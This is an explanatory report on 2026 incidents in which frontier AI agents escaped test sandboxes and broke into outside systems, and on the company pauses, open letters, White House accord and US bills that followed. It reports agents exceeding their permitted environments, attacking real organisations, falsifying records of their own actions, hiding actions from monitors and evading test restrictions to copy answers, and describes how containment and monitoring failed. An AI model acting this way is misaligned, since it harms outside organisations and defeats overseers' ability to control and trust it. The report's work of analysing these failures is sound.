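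AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. No agent broke out of the sandbox that protected AISI's own systems. The case therefore differs from OpenAI's, where agents got through a barrier, and from Anthropic's, where the company thought a barrier existed.

The 8 per cent figure does not measure how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. The public versions have the filters that AISI removed, and few customers ask a model to hack into a network. The task was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions implied that it had no permitted solution. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

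The 122 runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so its behaviour could raise the incident count for the others. The average also hides large differences between models. Incidents occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 per cent) and none of the other five models' 44.

OpenAI has published some evidence that test conditions matter. Its model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the company repeated ExploitGym tests with the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT. AISI's test shows that the behaviour is possible, and that an operator who removes the filters and allows internet access needs another way to stop it.

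### Negligence or capability

Some security specialists see these incidents as familiar mistakes. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion article by a manager at the security company Forescout, compares them to a firewall that blocks one route while an overlooked connection leaves another open. Forescout has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but it fits Anthropic's cases well. Nobody checked whether the contractor's machines were really offline, and at least two of the three models got into their targets by basic, well-known methods. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Irregular insisted that its fault had not led to "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", which supports the same reading.

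OpenAI also made ordinary mistakes that a careful security team could have avoided with existing methods. It gave many agents the same login for the software server, left its monitoring off and let a run continue after an alert.

Others think AI is becoming more capable faster than people can build the security needed to contain it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that making computers secure enough for robust containment will probably take years, and that more escapes are likely unless developers slow down. The center campaigns on AI risk, and its timescale is a forecast, but the OpenAI case offers some support. The company had tested its sandbox, yet the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. After staff repaired the server in July, agents found another way out within about a day of the tests restarting. Wijk and colleagues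 also found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a sandbox that can contain one agent may not be enough for a thousand that can communicate.

AISI's experience supports both views, because the models had become more dangerous and the institute had failed to respond to a change it was well placed to see. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

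In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrongly told that everything they could reach was simulated. It changed its mind after further experiments. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as the open connection. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline.

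Negligence and growing capability can both be causes, and each makes the other more dangerous. An open connection in a test of a much weaker model would probably have done little harm, because the model could not have found and broken into a company by itself. The same oversight with Mythos 5 exposed 15 outside systems. OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to get out, and the company's poor monitoring gave them days to act.

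The remedy depends on how much each cause contributed. If carelessness caused nearly all the failures, enforceable security standards and inspections would prevent most future incidents. If capability is the larger cause, developers may also have to delay some models until they improve their defences. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat. The evidence so far points more to missing basic precautions than to precautions that would have failed, since OpenAI's own monitoring could have given it a day's warning. There is less evidence on whether such precautions will still work against the next generation of agents.

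### What the law required

No American AI law in force at the time required developers to isolate these tests, although a company that had promised isolation in its framework and failed to provide it could have broken California's SB 53. The sandboxes in the EU's Code of Practice are meant to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, and none of the companies reported a model doing so. The European Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

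Whether anyone had to report the incidents depends on the case:

- **OpenAI and Hugging Face.** Nobody was killed or injured, so California's reporting duty would apply only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7 per cent of the records examined. A regulator could call that deception, but would still have to establish the increase in risk.
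- **Anthropic.** The company reports that its models never tried to hide what they had done, so its incidents probably fell outside the duty altogether.
- **Meta, and OpenAI's models at Irregular.** The known facts are unauthorised access through a connection left open by mistake. Without deception or physical harm, that would probably not count either.
- **The Medicare portal.** SB 53 directs reports to California officials, so it would not have required a developer to tell the Australian government.
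- **The UK test.** AISI is a government body and not a developer, and Britain had no law specifically on frontier AI. It disclosed the incident by choice.

Older laws on data breaches might apply where an agent took personal information. They usually require the organisation that held the data to notify people, which it cannot do if it has not noticed the theft. Responsibility for the damage is also unsettled. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

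### What outsiders could not establish

Most of what the public knows comes from the companies whose safeguards failed. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting outside researchers early and giving them more than a thousand complete records. But it also set the limits of their work, and they could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how the company had investigated itself. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers said the report discloses any important removal. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to read most of the material. As a result, the only support for OpenAI's explanation of why staff did not act on the warning in May is the company's own account.

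Anthropic also searched its own records, but its search of 141,006 runs missed a fourth incident that was discovered later. A later, much larger search found all four known cases. However, one of the company's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. An automated search for similar cases could make the same mistake.

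Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered, had withheld the logs and had not said whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before July. Irregular knows about tests for several competing developers, but its published findings did not give the total number of incidents, according to The Record.

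METR has since called for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work. It estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, whereas the researchers at OpenAI had six days on the premises. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR access to staff and records beyond the known incidents.

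## Pauses, pledges and the scientists' letter, July to December 2026

After the containment failures of the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, although no law or agency required them to. Over the same months, their employees, their chief executives and several hundred scientists asked for limits on every developer. The White House obtained promises from six companies, but no authority can enforce them.

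### The companies' pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

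Anthropic reported in August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In November it postponed pre-training its next frontier model. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July and August | Anthropic, from November |
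|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking skill | An agent in training got limited internet access on 20 September | Its models' break-ins at outside organisations | No incident; Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training, testing and internal tool use with the most capable models | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Pre-training of the next frontier model |
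| What continued | Smaller runs, while the largest waited | Work with less capable models | Lower-risk training | Smaller research projects |
| Length | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | Several weeks | At least six weeks, to January |
| Who decides on resuming | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, which may extend the delay |
| Could an outsider check? | Only from OpenAI's statements | Outside reviewers had not verified OpenAI's repairs | Only from Anthropic's statements | Only if Anthropic lets evaluators in |

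During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how staff had configured some services, and used them to leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

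According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool in widely used web software. The flaw could let an attacker run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers then released a corrected version.

The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

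OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In early November the company still introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which has a Critical rating for hacking, according to a headline from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

By early December, OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, while Anthropic was still holding back its next model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters, mainly to protect their weights from theft. Anthropic says it will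 extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

### How much the pauses prove

These decisions are evidence that a company in a race will sometimes stop without being forced to. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run and said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Anthropic's delay is especially notable because it did not follow an incident, and because in February the company had abandoned its formal pledge to pause.

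But each company also decided what its pause covered and when it was safe to continue, and later events cast doubt on OpenAI's judgement in August. OpenAI had strengthened the security of its research environments and tested them with its own attacks before restarting the largest run on 28 August. An agent in training reached the internet 23 days later. OpenAI noticed and stopped the affected run, so its monitoring had improved since July, but its preparations had still missed a configuration error or failed to prevent a new one. An independent inspector might have missed it too, but would have had no commercial reason to hurry the restart.

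Outsiders also can't easily tell what a pause costs. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, and they rose 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay. A broker recommended the shares and an index provider added them on the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the decision, though it does suggest that a six-week delay did not alarm them. Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor, argued that slowing down suits the leading companies, since each new model costs more than the last. A pause that costs a company little is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required giving up a year's revenue.

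### What staff and executives asked for

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". In it they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists.

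The AI lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This was a smaller request than the six-month halt sought in the 2023 letter, but it came from people who would have to carry it out. OpenAI endorsed it, saying that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to control the pace. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues for preparing early because governments that wait until they need such tools may have only much cruder ones.

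Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He had two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with bad aims could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An extra year or two before models became that capable could, he thought, greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

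1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an independent team permanent access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, examines training as well as finished models, and reports incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
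3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave the danger from internal use, where this summer's failures occurred.

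Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that hold everyone at their current positions. Amodei's diagnosis could still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

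Amodei comes closer to this criticism in his follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls for legislation. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. He would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block a release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, restrict how far AI could improve itself without people, and bar companies without suitable safeguards from training or using models above ability levels set by the regulator.

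One of Amodei's proposed measures is a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to improve the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first under a future law, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which safety work can continue.

Suppose that a company builds a new model every 90 days and uses each one to develop the next. A 14-day pause in that work after each model would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, and the company would complete about 3.5 cycles a year instead of 4.1. With a 90-day pause, it would complete about two. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait a small first step.

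### Safety cases and OpenAI's moving limit

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. Before moving to the next level of capability, a developer would have to show that it had reliable safeguards against the risks at that level, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model was doing.

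Such a demonstration is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's idea would require the argument earlier, before a large training run begins, because a developer reaches the next level by training.

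For example, a company might claim that no agent in a planned run can reach outside computers, and support the claim with a map of every network connection, the results of attempts to break out, and a test of how quickly staff can stop the run. A reviewer could then ask about the weakest part, such as a software server that sits between the agents and the internet. OpenAI's agents escaped through such a server in July. The method depends on how good the reviewer is, so a safety case adds little protection if the company approves it itself.

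OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence partly by its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The score also doesn't show whether a model has become better at hacking or at poetry. The essay did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

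### Which proposals the companies have carried out

The companies have made the most progress on measures they can take alone. Anthropic has postponed its training run and adopted the 14-day wait. Its temporary arrangement with METR falls short of the permanent presence Amodei described. OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators and to publish perplexity results regularly.

AI companies have hardly begun to coordinate a slowdown, partly because of competition law. Companies that agree to produce less may be forming an illegal cartel, and a joint slowdown could look similar. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an arrangement would be legal. A slowdown required by statute would not have this problem.

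The third step looks furthest away. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei made that reading more plausible by also backing tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China in his essay.

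Critics who fear superintelligence think even the full plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most safety problems with today's systems, but doubts it will be enough for much more capable ones. He calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", even though they may be the best in the industry. He also thinks that by racing towards superintelligence, the company encourages others to do the same.

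### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

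The accord's promise of an outside audit goes beyond the White House commitments of 2023, which nobody checked that companies were keeping. Illinois will require similar audits from 2028, and a company that refuses one there could owe a penalty. A company that drops its auditor under the accord risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter, since the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June, but companies can't plan around a threat that depends on the president's mood. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

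According to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, the administration favors a voluntary code because binding rules could hold back innovation while the United States competes with China. The accord also took far less time than a statute would have, and it includes Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The objection is that the companies' earlier voluntary promises did not prevent the summer's failures. The accord also has no penalties, so it would do little to restrain a company that was strongly tempted to ignore it.

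### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, two weeks after the accord, a group of AI and security researchers published an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. Reported totals differ because people kept adding their names. On the first day, Agence France-Presse reported more than 200 signatures, and Reuters reported about 400 in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). dpa-AFX reported 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499 by 19 October.

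The letter deals with containment and does not ask anyone to slow down. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes its three recommendations:

- **Air-gapping by default.** Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt containment systems that give a high degree of assurance, and should "initially default to air gapping".
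- **An international body.** Governments and experts should create an organisation that sets standards for safely giving such models more access, including to the internet. It would also keep a record of containment failures.
- **Mandatory reports.** Organisations must report security incidents involving a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The reporting rule would fill a large gap in the state laws because developers would have to report the containment failure itself. It would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims, even though nobody was hurt. Developers could still report only the failures they noticed.

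The letter is less complete on enforcement. It covers any organisation with a "cyber-capable" model, but many ordinary coding models can find some software flaws, so the new body would have to decide how skilled a model must be to count. The letter's three recommendations also do not give that body the power to stop a test or fine a developer, so national governments would presumably have to provide those powers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and releases and receive incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

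Yann LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential danger from AI. His view partly matches the letter, which describes some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's argument does not count against an air gap, because poor engineering is a reason to require better engineering whatever one thinks about extinction. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had a different objection. She considered the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

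### What an air gap can and cannot do

A real air gap would have prevented the attacks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made on outside organisations, because a model without a network connection cannot reach a distant server, however inventive its hacking.

The disconnection has to be physical. dpa-AFX's definition also includes "logical" isolation, in which software blocks traffic between machines that remain connected. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents in roughly this way, and its red-team exercise later found more routes through such barriers. Someone must also inspect the machines, since Anthropic wrongly believed its test environments were offline. An air gap does not protect other computers on the same side of it. An agent on a disconnected research cluster could still take control of that cluster, or hide harmful code in results that an employee later copies to a connected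 machine.

The table shows what developers could still do with a model on disconnected machines.

| Work | Possible behind an air gap? |
|---|---|
| Attack a practice network | Yes, if staff build the whole network inside |
| Install software during a task | Yes, if staff copy a library of it in beforehand |
| Search the live web for hacking tools | No |
| Let an outside group test the model remotely | No; testers must visit, or the developer must give them the weights |
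| Serve customers over the internet | No |

Losing live web access matters because a real attacker would have it. OpenAI said that Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed web access in July so that agents could find their own tools and work in more realistic conditions. A model that seems harmless offline might be dangerous once it can look up a recent exploit. Testers can copy part of the web into the sealed environment, but they have to guess what the model would look for.

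Losing remote testing is more awkward, because the voluntary pauses most lacked outside checks. Evaluators would have to work on the developer's premises, as Amodei's embedded teams would, or hold a copy of the weights, which someone might steal. Governments can also obstruct outside checks. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models.

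An air gap no longer works once a company releases a model, because customers need to connect to it. A business that buys a coding agent wants it to download software, read documentation and work on live systems. Keeping every cyber-capable model offline would mean withdrawing many of these products, including from defenders who use them to find flaws. Models with published weights are even harder to contain, because the developer can disconnect its own machines but not the copies that other people run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, got around the restrictions of a test environment and copied answers from a public website, according to InfoCom.

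The scientists wanted standards for safer access as well as an air gap because they expected some models to stay connected. InfoCom reports that, for those models, the letter proposes weighing the range of permitted actions against how poorly people can predict a model's behaviour. A company might let an agent read web pages but require a person's approval before it logs in to a server or publishes code. Each approval takes time, and customers who pay for an agent that works by itself have a reason to switch the approvals off.

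## Bills, investigations and the new Congress, July to December 2026

The scientists' letter left enforcement to national governments. By then, members of the U.S. Congress had introduced three bills that would let officials stop work on a dangerous AI model or would ban some models. None had passed by the start of December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but President Trump opposes compulsory licensing and can veto what they pass.

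### Three federal bills

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) were introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Each has sponsors from both parties. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act followed in September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
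|---|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged? | Companies that offer a very large AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for bigger spenders | Anyone developing advanced AI |
| What triggers the duty? | Training computation worth over $100 million; an emergency order also needs an incident | Training above 10^26 operations; an emergency order also needs an imminent catastrophic risk | Training with at least 10^25 operations for the pause; superintelligent abilities for the ban |
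| Who checks? | The Department of Homeland Security, with subpoenas and inspections | Private auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Who can order a stop? | The secretary of homeland security | The commerce secretary | The act itself imposes the pause and the ban, and the new department enforces them |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; prison for wilful defiance | Up to 20 years in prison, and a ban from the industry |

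### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days and revise them every year. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

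If the secretary of homeland security determined that such an incident had occurred, he or she could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- A model resists a lawful instruction to shut down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
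- A model hides an ability, an intention or an action from a system that monitors it or could shut it down.
- People lose control of a model, which means that it pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as refused. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

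Unlike the state laws, the bill would let an official stop a model without first getting a judge's approval. But the official could act only after an incident, so the power would limit the damage from a containment failure but would not prevent the first one.

### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began inside a test. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement, so the drafters could hardly have had this case in mind.

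The exclusion for testing is the larger obstacle. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were working on a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the agents were no longer red-teaming once they were on servers OpenAI did not control. But OpenAI could argue that they were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or require to happen in a controlled environment.

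The bill's text lets CISA redefine only which companies and which technology the bill covers, so the agency could not remove the testing exclusion by rule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports instead that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers.

It is also unclear whether the models would qualify. Roll Call describes the agent as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased model. A model counts as "covered technology" based only on its training cost, so an unreleased model can meet that definition. But the company must also offer "such technology" to others and have earned $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means each model separately, the bill would not cover the unreleased model, or any model in its first months on sale, because it would have earned nothing the year before. If it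 means all of a company's large models together, OpenAI would qualify through its older products, and the bill would cover its unreleased models too.

Apart from these two doubts, the breach would probably have counted. Concealment and loss of control count even if they cause no damage, and some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions. An order would still have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, a week after the break-in, and would have had until 4 August to report it.

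Congress has a good reason to exclude testing. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they might test less if every instance could lead to a shutdown order. The bill could still cover escapes if it excluded only what a model does inside the test environment. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet on 20 September was in training, so the exclusion might not have applied to it.

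### The cost of defying an order

The bill's penalties are much larger than the states' but small relative to a leading developer's revenue. The table compares the maximum daily penalties with Anthropic's revenue run rate in May, about $129 million a day.

| Maximum daily penalty | Share of a day's revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation: $2 million | 1.6% | 22 minutes |
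| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order: $10 million | 7.8% | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order: $20 million | 15.5% | 3 hours 44 minutes |

Suppose the government orders this company to withdraw a model that brings in half its revenue, or about $64 million a day. If running the model costs 60 cents for every dollar of sales, obeying the order costs about $26 million a day in lost profit, and defying it costs $20 million in fines. The fine alone would not make obeying cheaper. It would for a model that brings in a tenth of the company's revenue, because the fine would exceed the model's sales.

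A company would be unlikely to base its decision on the fine alone. The department could ask the attorney general to sue, and executives who then ignored a court order could be punished for contempt. Many customers would also leave a company that openly defied the government over a dangerous model. But the department could impose a penalty only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and it would have to consider whether the company had tried in good faith to comply.

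### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create a broader system of oversight. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its requirements would increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer is one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

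The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows that in June the sponsors had instead defined a large developer by revenue above $500 million, as the states do. Counting spending covers laboratories that invest heavily but sell little, though a laboratory with no revenue would still avoid a large developer's duties, however much it spent.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year, much as Illinois will require. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the framework, which the state laws lack. Very large developers would need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, including for internal use. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Experts could reach very different conclusions,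 since nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe well.

The verifiers would report to the department at least every six months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) adds that they would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they have assessed. That would make them easier to recruit, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful, though they could still lose their licence.

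The bill would require developers of any size to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and that category has no exception for tests. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, although the bill does not define loss of control.

The power to stop a model belongs to the commerce secretary and works in stages:

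1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. As in California's SB 53, that means more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion of damage in one incident.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decides that there is no time.
3. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.
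4. After making a full written finding, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

An order could stop training or internal use, which the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic did not do. It would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. The order would have to list any corrections by the developer that would be enough to have it lifted. The government would have to publish final orders with sensitive details removed.

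The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still send another letter like the one in June by giving a different reason. The June letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, which is not necessarily a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

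The same clause could weaken the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills as written. The clause blocks orders under any other law that does not expressly refer to the FRONTIER Act's procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security could still issue an order in response to an incident that had already happened, but the developer could challenge an order issued mainly to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

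### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to enforce the industry's own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, and argues that none of the companies took meaningful steps to honour them. The companies paused some work this summer and autumn, but decided for themselves when to resume.

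According to The Standard, the House version would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already in use. The threshold is about half the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, so the pause would affect many existing models. Read literally, the bill would also prevent a developer from retraining a model to correct a dangerous flaw.

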